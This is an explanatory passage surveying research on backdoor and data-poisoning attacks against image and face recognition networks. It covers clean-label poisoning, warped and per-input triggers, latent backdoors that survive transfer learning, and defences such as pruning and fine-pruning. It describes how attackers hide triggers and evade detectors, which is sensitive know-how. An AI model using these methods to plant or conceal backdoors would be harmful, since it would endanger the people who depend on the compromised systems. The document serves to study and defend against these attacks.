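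The researchers propose a way to defend the embedding network against backdoors without knowing the trigger. When they trained the network from scratch, it learned the poisoned identity faster than ordinary ones, probably because a patch is easier to recognise than a face. After every 500 batches, they removed the identity that the network recognised best, until they had removed ten. This removed the poisoned identity early in training, and the backdoor disappeared in all five network designs they tried. Removing nine clean identities hardly matters in a collection of thousands, but a company that trained a network on its own 100 employees would lose almost a tenth of them from the training data.

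## Poisoned images that carry correct labels or no visible trigger

Most of the poisoned photographs in the 2017 and 2021 face studies are labeled with the wrong person's name, which a human checker can spot however faint the trigger is. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) points out more generally that an image with an invisible trigger still does not match its label.

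In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry showed that it takes little work to find poisoned images with wrong labels. They trained a network on 1,024 clean images and used it to compute the loss on each of the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, 100 of which had a trigger and a new label. They expected the loss to be higher where the label was wrong. Someone who looked only at the 300 images with the highest loss would find about 20 of the poisoned ones, whereas 300 random images would contain fewer than one on average. Finding one also makes the others easier to find, since they all have the same pattern in the corner.

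### What each disguise costs

An attacker can keep the labels correct, hide the trigger, or do both. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) describes trigger design as a trade-off between how well the attack works, how hard the trigger is to notice, and how well the backdoor withstands defences. The table lists the main choices.

| Choice | What the attacker gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
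| Faint trigger instead of a visible one | People are less likely to notice it | More poisoned samples, and often a stronger trigger at test time |
| Change to the whole image instead of a small patch | There is no single spot for a defender to find | It is hard to produce in front of a camera |
| Trigger that varies with the input instead of a fixed one | Defences that search for one pattern fail | Control of the training, and a new calculation for every input |
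| Correct labels instead of wrong ones | A check of the labels finds nothing | More poisoned samples, and usually more knowledge of the data and the network |
| Backdoor for one person instead of anyone | Fewer people set it off by accident | Only that person can use it |

Attacks that use correctly labeled images usually take more preparation than attacks that use wrongly labeled ones. *Checkerboard* (2026) compares ten earlier clean-label attacks and finds that nine involve a learning step and eight need access to data. Emphasizing these requirements favors the paper's own proposed attack, which has neither.

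### Why a correct label teaches the network little about the trigger

The obvious clean-label attack adds the trigger to images of the target class, such as birds, and keeps their correct label. Turner and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes with 5,000 training images each. Even when a quarter of the target class's training images had the trigger, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

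The toy model shows why. Let its score for "bird" now be

score = b + u·s + v·t

where s measures how clearly the picture shows a bird, u is the weight on that, and t is again 1 if the trigger is present. The gradient on v is still (p − y)·t. If the bird is easy to recognise, the network may already give the right label a probability of 99%. The gradient is then −0.01, and v hardly changes. A picture of a dog falsely labelled "bird" might start at 1.8%, which gives a gradient of −0.98, almost a hundred times as large.

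Turner and colleagues therefore made the birds harder to recognise before adding the trigger. If an altered picture starts at 30%, for example, the gradient on v is −0.70, although the label is still correct. Their more successful method borrows from adversarial examples. It looks for the picture x′ that solves

maximise L(x′, y) while ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, y is its correct label, and L is the loss of a separate network that the attacker has already trained. The limit ε, which Turner and colleagues set to 300, keeps the new picture close to the original. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a change of that size spread evenly would alter each value by about 5 out of 255. This is no larger than the noise in the 2017 single-photo attack, but the change here is chosen to raise the loss.

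This attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes with 75 altered images, or 0.15% of the training set. The version with wrong labels was already very effective with 75 images, so using correct labels made the attack less effective. Accuracy on clean images stayed the same except when Turner and colleagues altered every image in the target class. The network then relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified all clean images of that class.

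Their other method used a generative network to blend each bird image slightly towards another class, such as horses. It worked less well, perhaps because the results were blurry. A network trained on blurry birds can learn to use the trigger only when the image has few other clear features, so the features of a sharp dog picture outweigh the trigger at test time. An experiment with random noise supports this explanation, since adding a little noise to the poisoned images strengthened the attack but adding a lot weakened it.

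Turner and colleagues also tracked the loss on the poisoned images during training. The loss was low with the trigger and stayed high when they removed it, which is good evidence that the network relied on the trigger to recognise these images.

The trigger was a black-and-white pattern of three by three pixels, and *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) objects that it remains noticeable. Turner and colleagues also tested a fainter version that changed each pixel value by only 16. With this version, 75 poisoned images were no longer enough for the attack to work, but 300 were. As with the blended patterns of 2017, the attacker could use the faint version in training and the full-strength one later. Wherever the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, the full-strength one worked nearly every time.

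Random flips and crops during training made the corner pattern almost useless. But when Turner and colleagues put the pattern in all four corners, the same flips and crops strengthened the attack. They suspect that the extra variation makes the images harder to learn, which makes the trigger more useful to the network.

This attacker only needs to contribute data, but the main experiments assume the attacker also knows the network's design, the training procedure and the kind of images used. When Turner and colleagues calculated the changes to the images with a different design and a different image collection, the attack was weaker but still clearly better than the obvious version. They based their claim that the pictures look correctly labelled on their own inspection, and they report no test with independent checkers.

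### A slight warp as the trigger

People are good at spotting things added to a picture, such as a small pattern in the corner. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) instead warps the picture slightly. It gives each point on a four-by-four grid a small random shift, then fills in the shifts between the points smoothly. The same warp serves as the trigger for every picture.

The backdoor worked on 99.55% of warped CIFAR-10 images and 98.78% of warped German traffic signs, while accuracy on clean images was 94.15% and 98.97%. To test whether people could see the warp, Nguyen and Tran explained the attack to 40 participants and showed them 25 genuine traffic signs mixed with 25 altered ones. Participants misjudged 28% of the images, compared with at most 7.7% for the four older triggers in the test.

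The participants correctly identified 61% of the warped signs, although Nguyen and Tran call the trigger imperceptible. The participants also wrongly flagged 17% of the genuine signs, which would matter more in practice. If one sign in ten were warped, fewer than three in ten of the flagged signs would actually be warped.

Networks trained in the ordinary way responded to tiny pixel errors left by the warping, and the detection program Neural Cleanse flagged these networks. Nguyen and Tran therefore added training images with other random warps and the correct labels, so that the network could fit the data only by learning the particular warp. Neural Cleanse no longer flagged the network. STRIP, another detection method, also failed because it blends two pictures, which destroys the warp.

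The attacker in *WaNet* runs the training and uses wrong labels, which the customer never sees, so the warp mainly has to fool someone who looks at the images coming in during use. Nguyen and Tran also photographed 50 warped images on a screen, and the backdoor worked on 96% of them. But this is a weaker physical attack than wearing a pair of glasses, because people cannot warp their own faces in front of a camera.

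### A new trigger for every picture

Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being the same for every input. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) varies the trigger's pattern and position. Nguyen and Tran (2020) go further in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* and calculate a separate trigger for each image that should not work on any other.

They train a second network g that takes a picture x and produces its trigger g(x). Left alone, g would settle on one pattern for everything, so Nguyen and Tran add a penalty:

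‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

This is large if two different pictures x and x′ get nearly the same trigger. During training they also put some triggers on the wrong pictures and keep the correct labels, so the classifier learns to ignore a trigger made for a different picture.

The table gives the results in per cent.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success, matching trigger | Accuracy with another picture's trigger |
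|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.54 | 99.54 | 95.25 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 94.65 | 99.32 | 88.16 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 99.27 | 99.84 | 96.80 |

A defender who recovered one picture's trigger and tried it on other pictures would see mostly correct answers. Neural Cleanse found no suspiciously small pattern, as expected if no single pattern works on every picture. However, using one picture's trigger on another still lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than six percentage points.

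This attacker also controls the training and must use g again for every attack. The triggers are easier to see than a warp. In the *WaNet* paper, Nguyen and Tran count their own input-aware attack among those that people can spot.

### Sunglasses that appear in no training photograph

In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) leave the trigger out of the poisoned images, unlike in the attacks described so far. The poisoned photographs show the target without sunglasses and are labeled with the target's own name. After training, when another person puts on real sunglasses, the model identifies them as the target.

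To test this, the researchers collected 21,238 photographs of ten volunteers with seven triggers: earrings, a fake beard, a headband, a hat, a sticker, sunglasses and a face mask. They give the example of an employee who wants the system to mistake him for the chief executive.

The most effective of their three methods is called gradient matching. The attacker first calculates how the weights would change if the victim trained on photographs of the employee in sunglasses, falsely labelled as the chief executive. Call this gradient g₁. The attacker then makes small changes to real photographs of the chief executive until they produce a gradient g₂ in nearly the same direction, by minimising

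1 − (g₁·g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

This is 0 if the two gradients point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Training on the altered photographs then moves the weights much as training on the mislabelled ones would have, although every label is correct.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent for five random pairs, with 10% of the target's photographs poisoned. In the first results column, the attacker adds photographs of the target in sunglasses. In the other two, the attacker uses gradient matching and changes each pixel value by at most 8 or 16 out of 255.

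| Wearer → target | Target in sunglasses | Changes up to 8 | Changes up to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 → 7 | 81.5 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Person 2 → 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.4 |
| Person 4 → 3 | 0.0 | 48.9 | 98.6 |
| Person 6 → 8 | 0.0 | 21.8 | 98.3 |
| Person 9 → 5 | 0.0 | 51.4 | 97.8 |

Clean accuracy stayed above 99%. The pair in the top row is weak evidence for the method, because even without poisoning the network mistook Person 1 in sunglasses for Person 7 about 26% of the time. Dao and colleagues think this happened because Person 7 wears eyeglasses in some photographs.

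With the other four pairs, the attack was reliable only at the higher limit, where the changes leave clearly visible artefacts. The researchers partly solved this by making the changes smoother and fitting them to the picture's content. This raised the success rate at the lower limit from 51.9% to 97.8% for one further pair.

Results also varied a lot between objects and people. At the lower limit, the face mask worked 93.7% of the time for one pair and 58.5% for another, while the sticker's success rate ranged from 0% to 65.1%. Sunglasses worn by Person 9 worked 51.4% of the time in one set of runs and 25.3% in another, even though the stated limit and poisoning rate were the same.

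The attack was much less successful in a test with animals, where it was meant to make a network misclassify a cat beside a tennis ball. In the main comparison, its success rate never exceeded 36.3%. Dao and colleagues suggest that this is because sunglasses hide the eyes, which the network needs to recognise a face, whereas a ball leaves the cat in full view.

### What the missing trigger demands of the attacker

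This attacker does not control the training, but needs much more than the insider in the 2017 study. Dao and colleagues assume that the attacker can access the training photographs, knows the network's design, has pictures of the wearer with the object, and is allowed to alter some of the target's photographs. An employee who maintains the photo archive might meet all of these conditions, but someone who contributes a few pictures probably would not.

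The backdoor is also meant to work for only one wearer, because colleagues in similar sunglasses could otherwise expose it. Other people wearing the trigger activated the backdoor 13.9% of the time with the sunglasses and 12.5% with the fake beard. Adding a term to the calculation cut these rates to 2.5% and 3.9%. The added term did little to stop lookalike objects from working for the intended wearer, and those resembling the fake beard still activated the backdoor about half the time.

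A person checking the photographs can look only for the faint changes, because the labels are correct and the trigger is absent. Software can detect the poisoned photographs more effectively. On one pair, Spectral Signatures, the outlier method from 2018, removed 97.3% of the poisoned photographs and reduced the attack's success rate from 99.7% to zero, but it also removed about a fifth of the clean photographs. In the 2021 study, where most of the photographs under the target's name were poisoned, it had found less than half of the poisoned ones.

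Activation Clustering removed 62.2% of the poisoned photographs and a method called SPECTRE removed 73.0%, but the attack still worked 99.7% of the time. These percentages fit a total of 37 poisoned photographs, of which 14 would have remained after Activation Clustering and 10 after SPECTRE. Dao and colleagues think that a small subset of the poisoned photographs causes most of the attack's effect. Among the checks on incoming pictures, STRIP caught none of the photographs with sunglasses, and the only check that caught many also rejected 65.3% of ordinary ones.

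### Twelve attacks against the same defences

Success rates from separate papers are hard to compare because the attackers have different powers and face different defences. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025) tested 12 attacks against 17 defences on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and a subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They distinguish three places where a defender can look: the input picture, the network's internal representation of it, and the weights.

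Xu and colleagues note that triggers invisible to people can stand out more in a network's internal representation than a plain patch or a blended cartoon does. They suggest this is because an invisible trigger changes the pixels less, so the network has to react to it more strongly. For example, *WaNet* was designed to get past people and Neural Cleanse, but newer defences that examine internal representations can detect it. Another attack in the comparison is well hidden in the internal representation but uses a patch that anyone can see.

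All 12 attacks were designed to be hard to detect in the image or in the network's representation of it. Xu and colleagues found that such attacks leave prominent backdoor neurons in the weights, much like the trigger neurons in BadNets. Defences that look for these neurons could weaken even the attacks that had evaded other checks.

The researchers then built an attack called Grond to avoid this. During training, it repeatedly prunes the neurons that react most strongly, so that the backdoor spreads over many neurons instead of a few. They report that Grond outperformed all 12 other attacks against four defences that remove neurons and five that fine-tune the network. They designed it after studying these defences, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would perform against later ones. Grond requires control of the training, so a dishonest model supplier could use it, but an insider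 who can only add photographs could not.

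## Backdoors that survive transfer to a new task

Customers often adapt a downloaded network to their own task, which changes some of its weights and might remove a backdoor that a dishonest supplier hid there. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives this by adapting a backdoored network for US traffic signs to Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting customer might.

The US network classified signs into three types, but the Swedish data have five, so the customer needs a new last layer. Gu and colleagues took a common approach, keeping all the convolutional layers and retraining the three fully connected layers after them from scratch, using only clean Swedish pictures. They also adapted a US network without a backdoor in the same way. The table gives the accuracy of both Swedish networks in per cent.

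| Type of sign | Clean, honest | Clean, backdoored | With trigger, honest | With trigger, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 69.5 | 74.0 | 71.9 | 62.4 |
| Mandatory | 55.3 | 69.0 | 50.5 | 46.7 |
| Prohibitory | 89.7 | 85.8 | 85.4 | 77.5 |
| Warning | 68.1 | 63.5 | 50.8 | 40.9 |
| Other | 59.3 | 61.4 | 56.9 | 44.2 |
| All signs | 72.7 | 74.9 | 70.2 | 61.6 |

The trigger lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points and the honest network's by 2.5, so the backdoor accounts for roughly 11 points. The backdoor had less effect on warning signs. There the trigger lowered the honest network's accuracy by 17.3 points, presumably because it covers part of the sign, and the backdoored network lost only about five points more. On signs without the trigger, the backdoored network was slightly more accurate than the honest one, so the customer would not have discovered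 the backdoor by testing accuracy.

### Where the 25% figure comes from

The abstract of *BadNets* reports a larger effect, an average drop in accuracy of 25% when the trigger is present. That figure comes from a further experiment, in which Gu and colleagues strengthened the backdoor before the transfer. They multiplied the weights leading into the trigger neurons by a factor k, then retrained the network on Swedish signs as before. The table shows five of the seven values of k they tried, with accuracy in per cent and the gap in percentage points.

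| k | Clean signs | Signs with trigger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 |
| 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 |
| 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

At k = 20, the backdoored network classified 45.1% of signs with the trigger correctly, compared with 70.2% for the honest network, a difference of 25.1 percentage points. Without amplification, the difference was 8.6 points.

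Gu and colleagues report that amplifying the backdoor lowers clean accuracy by 3%, but the drop is larger in their own figures. The amplified network's clean accuracy is 68.3%, which is 4.4 points below the honest network's and 6.6 points below the backdoored network's before amplification. A customer who also had an honest network might notice the drop, but most customers download only one network.

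The loss of clean accuracy also shows that the trigger neurons respond somewhat to clean Swedish signs, since amplifying these neurons would otherwise not affect accuracy on those signs. Above k = 50, the gap between accuracy on clean signs and on signs with the trigger hardly grows, because both fall at about the same rate.

### Why the detector survives but the target label does not

The neurons that respond to the trigger are in the last convolutional layer, which the customer kept, so a given picture produces the same activity there before and after the transfer. Gu and colleagues confirmed that these neurons also fire when a Swedish sign carries the trigger.

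The customer did discard the fully connected layers, which had linked those neurons to a wrong answer. The toy model suggests what the new layers do instead. Suppose the score for each Swedish label j is

scoreⱼ = evidence from the sign + vⱼ·t

where t is the activity of the trigger neurons and each weight vⱼ starts at a small random value. As before, clean examples cannot change these weights, because t is zero for them, so each vⱼ stays at its random starting value. When the trigger appears, it adds a different random amount to each of the five scores, and the network gives a wrong answer if these amounts outweigh the evidence from the sign. Amplification makes t larger, so this happens more often.

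This process does not steer the network toward a label the attacker chose, so Gu and colleagues counted the attack as successful if accuracy on signs with the trigger was low. They did not report a breakdown of the wrong answers. The toy model is only a rough explanation because the real network has three new layers instead of one.

The attack also depends on a customer downloading the wrong network. In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, which held 39 models and was then the most popular collection of pretrained networks. An attacker could edit its wiki to add a model or redirect an existing link. Twenty-two entries had no checksum, the short code that lets a user verify that a file is unchanged. One model's checksum did not match its file, probably through an oversight, and none of the 24 comments on that model mentioned the mismatch.

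### A trigger tied to someone the network does not know yet

Random errors might cause a road accident, but to open the director's safe room, an attacker needs the network to identify them as the director. A public network trained on celebrities has no label for the director. For this case, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, propose a "latent backdoor", which links the trigger to the network's internal representation of the director instead of to a label.

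Let h stand for the layers that the customer keeps and g for the layers that the customer retrains, so that the network's answer to a photograph x is g(h(x)). Before publishing the network, the attacker changes h so that, for any face x,

h(x with the trigger) ≈ h(clean photograph of the director)

The company then downloads the network, adds the director to its list of names and trains g on clean photographs of its staff. From these, g learns to output the director's name whenever it receives the representation on the right. A stranger with the trigger produces nearly the same representation, so g outputs the director's name for the stranger too. The clean photographs of the director therefore train the weights that the attacker needs, whereas clean training in the Swedish test had no effect on the weights that carried the trigger's signal.

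Until the company adds the director, the network has no output for that name, so testing the public network cannot reveal the misclassification. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger one label at a time, so it cannot search for this trigger before the director's label exists.

The attacker needs some photographs of the target, the means to retrain a large network, and a good guess about which layers customers will freeze, or leave unchanged. The guess is fairly easy because publishers often recommend which layers to freeze. Yao and colleagues point to tutorials from Google and Facebook that suggested training only the last layer. The attacker also needs a suitable trigger. In these experiments it was a square in the bottom right corner, covering 4% of the picture, with a pattern computed for the target. On traffic signs, randomly generated patterns worked less than 20% of the time.

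With the computed pattern, the attack made a network adapted from German to US traffic signs pick the chosen sign 100% of the time. It also worked 100% of the time on faces and irises, and 96.6% of the time on handwritten digits. Yao and colleagues describe accuracy on clean inputs as comparable to that of networks adapted from a clean original. That is true of three of the four tasks, but on faces accuracy was 91.8% instead of 97.4%, or about three times as many errors.

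### Politicians who might become president

In the first tests, the attacker's pictures of the target came from the same collection as the customer's. Yao and colleagues then described a hypothetical case in which the pictures came from different sources. Before a US election, an attacker publishes a face recognition network with latent backdoors for several possible winners. After the election, the White House staff adapt the network to recognize their own list of people, including the new president, which activates one of the backdoors.

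The attacker's side started from VGG-Face and used ten low-resolution pictures of each of nine political leaders, collected through Google. The staff's side used about 1,700 pictures of 13 members of Congress, taken from high-resolution YouTube videos. With a single target, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time when the attacker used all ten pictures and 90.0% of the time on average with only one. Clean accuracy was 97.1% and 96.7%, respectively.

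An attacker who does not know who will win would need a backdoor for each possible winner. The attack's success rate stayed close to 100% for up to three targets and fell to 60% for nine. Yao and colleagues think the rate falls because more triggers are harder to fit into the same weights.

These results show that the attacker does not need the customer's photographs, but the test was less realistic in other ways. The adapted network had only 13 possible outputs, each a person's name. The trigger was in a fixed corner of the image, so the test does not show that it would work if a person wore it in front of a camera, as friends of Chen and colleagues did with glasses.

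### What happens when the customer retrains more layers

The latent backdoor works only if the customer doesn't retrain the layers the trigger depends on. Yao and colleagues tested this on a different face task, with 65 public figures and a 16-layer network. They linked the trigger to the output of the 14th layer, and the attack worked as long as the customer froze the first 14 layers. When retraining reached the layers the trigger depended on, the success rate dropped to 0%.

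The 14th layer of this network is the first of three fully connected layers. Retraining all three from scratch, as in the Swedish test, would therefore probably have removed this backdoor. It would not have removed the one in the traffic-sign network, because there the attacker used the last convolutional layer.

Yao and colleagues could not move the backdoor to a much earlier layer. The early layers of VGG-Face produce about 25,000 values for each picture, and training often failed to bring the two representations together. They suggest that a customer could estimate the earliest layer an attacker could reach and retrain from there, but warn that an attacker with more data and computing power might reach an earlier one. With the same amount of data, retraining more layers also lowered accuracy, and people use transfer learning largely because they have little data.

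The other defenses tested reduced accuracy more. Blurring the images enough to cut the attack's success rate below 20% also cut accuracy below 65%. Removing neurons that contribute little to ordinary answers weakened the attack only after a quarter of them had been removed, and accuracy eventually fell below 11.5%.

Other work finds that ordinary backdoors fade when training changes the layers that contain them. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, concludes that fine-tuning a whole network virtually eliminates a backdoor in its feature extractor, unless the attacker has designed the trigger to last. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) reports a test in which a network was adapted from German to Belgian traffic signs. A BadNets backdoor faded slowly during fine-tuning, and a handcrafted one disappeared after one pass through the data. A backdoor built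 into the network's architecture remained, which makes sense because fine-tuning changes only the weights.

An attacker can also put the backdoor in weights that further training is unlikely to change much. *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes an attack that selects neurons partly for this reason, although it still assumes that the customer freezes the first layers.

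### Backdoors that become active through fine-tuning

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of frozen layers. It studies image encoders, networks that customers use as feature extractors, and lets the customer fine-tune every layer on clean data. The attacker first trains the encoder on both the backdoor and the customer's likely task, then suppresses the backdoor before release so that ordinary fine-tuning brings it back.

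The main tests covered three new tasks: reading house numbers, naming the scene in an aerial photograph, and deciding whether a tissue sample contains a tumour. The attacker's pictures came from the same collections as the customer's, but no picture appeared in both. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are common convolutional networks, and CLIP is a network trained on captioned pictures. The table gives average results in per cent.

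| Network | New task | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after fine-tuning | Clean accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | House numbers | 7.2 | 54.1 | 97.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Aerial scenes | 0.01 | 87.1 | 92.9 |
| CLIP | Aerial scenes | 6.1 | 60.4 | 95.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Tissue samples | 57.6 | 97.8 | 99.2 |
| CLIP | Tissue samples | 12.9 | 73.3 | 99.3 |

The aerial scenes are the best evidence, because there are 45 kinds of scene and the strongest older attack with a chosen target reached only 22.4% on ResNet-50. The tissue results are weaker evidence because there are only two labels and the figures include samples that already belong to the target label, "no tumour", so a network unaffected by the trigger would score about 50%. Two older attacks also reached 97% on the tissue task with ResNet-50, and on house numbers both came within two points of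 the new attack.

The low attack success rates before fine-tuning do not by themselves show that the backdoor was hidden. The released networks classified only about 2% of the clean aerial scenes correctly, which is what guessing among 45 labels would give, and a network that cannot yet do the task will rarely give the attacker's answer either. Better evidence is that two detection programs flagged none of five released ResNet-50 encoders. After fine-tuning, one of the programs flagged one network out of five, but the true target label was not among the five labels it ranked as most suspicious.

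### How far the new task can differ

Jin and colleagues then gave the customer a different collection of aerial photographs from the attacker's, though both collections included the target label, "parking lot". They used a stricter measure of success, the percentage of pictures of other scenes whose label the trigger changed to "parking lot". The attack scored 87.5% with ResNet-50, 48.9% with CLIP and 39.7% with DINOv2, another widely used encoder.

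A larger change in the pictures stopped the attack. In one test, the attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers, but the customer fine-tuned on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The labels were the same ten digits, and the network reached 99.4% accuracy on the new task. By the stricter measure, the attack success rate was 0.04%, compared with 45.2% when the customer used house numbers.

The backdoor also disappeared when the customer's data included clean, correctly labelled versions of all the pictures the attacker had poisoned. When it included only a quarter of them, the attack's average success rate fell from 99.6% to 45.8%, but the result varied widely between runs. Having more data helped much less. When the customer had about 200 times as much data as the attacker, the attack still worked 55.3% of the time.

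Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker has to predict the type of task and the target label, and that they left several other ways of adapting a network untested. They do not claim that the attack transfers to unrelated tasks. They also tested CLIP-Inspector, a program designed for CLIP, on five CLIP networks, and it detected the backdoor in all of them. It reduced the attack's success rate to 2.2% while accuracy stayed at 95.1%.

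More general repairs were less reliable. Removing little-used neurons from the fine-tuned ResNet-50 cut the attack's success rate from 87.1% to 20.1%, but accuracy fell to 61.7%. When the researchers retrained the network on clean data to restore its accuracy, the attack's success rate rose to 47.6%.

Jin and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning reactivates the backdoor. Their mathematical results give conditions under which the customer's network will behave like the ones the attacker simulated, but do not explain how clean training strengthens the response to the trigger. In their experiments, the backdoor came back more strongly when the encoder had also learned the customer's task well (a correlation of 0.54). They suggest that the backdoor and the task then share internal features, which makes it harder for fine-tuning to erase one and keep the other. This cannot be the whole explanation,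 because an older attack that also learned the task stayed below 20%. The choice of trigger also mattered. Fine-tuning largely erased the effect of noise and wave patterns, but not that of a trigger computed to work on many fine-tuned networks.

The suppression step is mainly meant to hide the backdoor at release, and it seems to contribute little to the backdoor's return. On house numbers, the final success rate was 52.4% without suppression and 59.2% with it.

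### Separating frozen layers from the attack's design

In the Swedish test, freezing layers was enough for the backdoor to partly survive. Gu and colleagues had not designed the original backdoor for transfer, but the customer never changed the layers that detected its trigger. Amplifying the trigger neurons, a design choice, made the damage worse but did not let the attacker choose the network's answer.

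The latent backdoor needs a trigger designed to imitate its target, a particular person, and frozen layers that preserve the imitation. Jin and colleagues tested this attack with every layer open to training. On aerial scenes, it succeeded 2.3% of the time with ResNet-50 and 1.9% with CLIP, about the same as guessing.

Their own attack reached 87.1% and 60.4% under the same conditions, so frozen layers cannot explain its survival. In one run on house numbers, the customer used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The attack worked 55.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% after full fine-tuning. This suggests that changing the original weights makes little difference to this attack, though one run is weak evidence.

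A company that adapts a public face network by training only a new last layer is therefore exposed to latent backdoors. Retraining every layer would probably stop them, but it might not stop a backdoor built to survive full fine-tuning if the supplier had correctly guessed both the task and the person to impersonate. Jin and colleagues did not test their attack on faces.

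## Why fine-tuning on clean data can leave a backdoor in place

A company can also fine-tune a network without changing its task. The owner of the face recognition lock could keep the list of 100 names and train the network a little longer on clean photographs of the staff. This removes a backdoor only if the extra training changes the weights that the backdoor depends on.

### What clean photographs do to the trigger weight

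In the toy model, t is 0 in every clean photograph, so the gradient on the trigger weight v is also 0, no matter how many clean photographs the company uses. Only weight decay changes v. This common training setting shrinks every weight slightly at each step, to stop weights from growing very large. If η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and λ is the strength of the decay, then

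new v = v·(1 − ηλ)

With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0005, each step removes 0.0005% of v. After 10,000 steps, v has fallen from 8 to about 7.6. If b is still −4, the probability of the target label for a photograph with the trigger has fallen from 98.2% to about 97.4%. With 1,000 photographs in batches of 100, 10,000 steps take 1,000 passes through the data. Reducing v to 4, where the probability is 50%, would take about 139,000 steps.

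A photograph with the trigger and the right name would work much faster. Suppose an accountant wears the red-framed glasses in one of the new photographs, and the company labels it with her own name. Then t is 1 and the gradient on v is +0.98, so training lowers v. If b stayed the same, about 500 steps on this photograph would lower v to 4. But the company doesn't know the glasses are the trigger, so it has no reason to take that photograph. *BAN* (2024), which proposes a way to detect and remove backdoors, also attributes the failure of standard fine-tuning to clean data that never activate the backdoor.

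### Where real networks differ

A real network rarely has a weight that only the trigger uses. As in the VGG-Face test, the target's score in the last layer is w·h(x) + b, and the trigger adds w·d to it, where d is the change it makes to the internal representation h(x). One training step on a clean photograph changes the trigger's effect w·d by

−η (p − y) (h(x)·d)

The product h(x)·d measures how much the clean photograph's representation overlaps with the change the trigger makes. This product is always zero in the toy model but usually nonzero in a real network, so training on clean photographs can disturb the backdoor by accident.

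The direction of the change depends on who is in the photograph. If a colleague wears glasses that resemble the trigger, h(x)·d is positive, and p − y is also positive because the label is not the director's, so the step weakens the backdoor. If the director wears similar glasses, p − y is negative and the step strengthens the backdoor.

Training on a clean photograph usually changes the network's weights only slightly, because the change depends on p − y, the network's error on that photograph, and a backdoored network makes few errors on clean photographs. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) suggests this as a reason why ordinary fine-tuning fails to remove backdoors.

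If the company trains the earlier layers too, changes to their weights can also alter what the later layers receive. A filter that detects red frames may share inputs with filters that detect eyebrows, so a small adjustment for eyebrows could stop the network from detecting the frames. The toy model therefore shows why a backdoor can survive fine-tuning, but it can't be used to predict whether a particular one will.

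### Fine-Pruning: removing the neurons that clean data never use

In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg tested fine-tuning on three networks with backdoors from earlier research.

For the face network, Liu and colleagues reused the digital sunglasses attack of Chen and colleagues, with the same DeepID design and 1,283 people from the same YouTube collection. But they trained the network anew, using 100 photographs of each person, and added the sunglasses to photographs of 180 people. Even if they poisoned only one photograph of each of those 180 people, the poisoned photographs would make up about 0.16% of the training data, more than ten times the share in the 2017 test with 57 photographs. Because the sunglasses were digital, the result is not direct evidence about real glasses.

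The second network recognises spoken digits, and a noise pattern makes it output the next digit up. The third is the traffic-sign detector from BadNets, in the version where a Post-it note triggers a random wrong label.

All three networks use a function called ReLU, which outputs zero whenever a neuron's weighted sum is negative. A neuron that outputs zero is dormant. It passes nothing to the next layer, and the gradient on its incoming weights is also zero. If a neuron is dormant on every clean input and active only when the trigger is present, fine-tuning on clean data doesn't change its weights, apart from any weight decay.

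Liu and colleagues turned this into a defence called pruning. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean data drops too far. Removing the first neurons changes nothing, because neither clean inputs nor the trigger activate them. The neurons that respond to the trigger are removed next, which disables the backdoor. Accuracy on clean data begins to fall only after that.

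The backdoors stopped working after pruning removed between 68% and 82% of the neurons in that layer. Liu and colleagues stopped pruning when accuracy had dropped by about 4%. By then, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

### An attack that expects pruning

An attacker who trains the network can prepare for a defender who prunes dormant neurons. Liu and colleagues first trained a clean network and removed its dormant neurons. They then trained the smaller network on poisoned data, so that the backdoor had to use the same neurons as the ordinary task. Finally, they put the removed neurons back with lower biases to keep them dormant. A defender who prunes this network removes those neurons first, which leaves the backdoor in place. On the face recognition network, the attack kept working until pruning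 had pushed clean accuracy below 23%.

The combined defence, fine-pruning, prunes the network and then fine-tunes what remains. Against the original attack, pruning removes the trigger neurons and fine-tuning repairs the lost accuracy. Against the adapted attack, pruning removes only decoy neurons, but clean inputs now activate the neurons that hold the backdoor, so fine-tuning can change those neurons. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success, in per cent.

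| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
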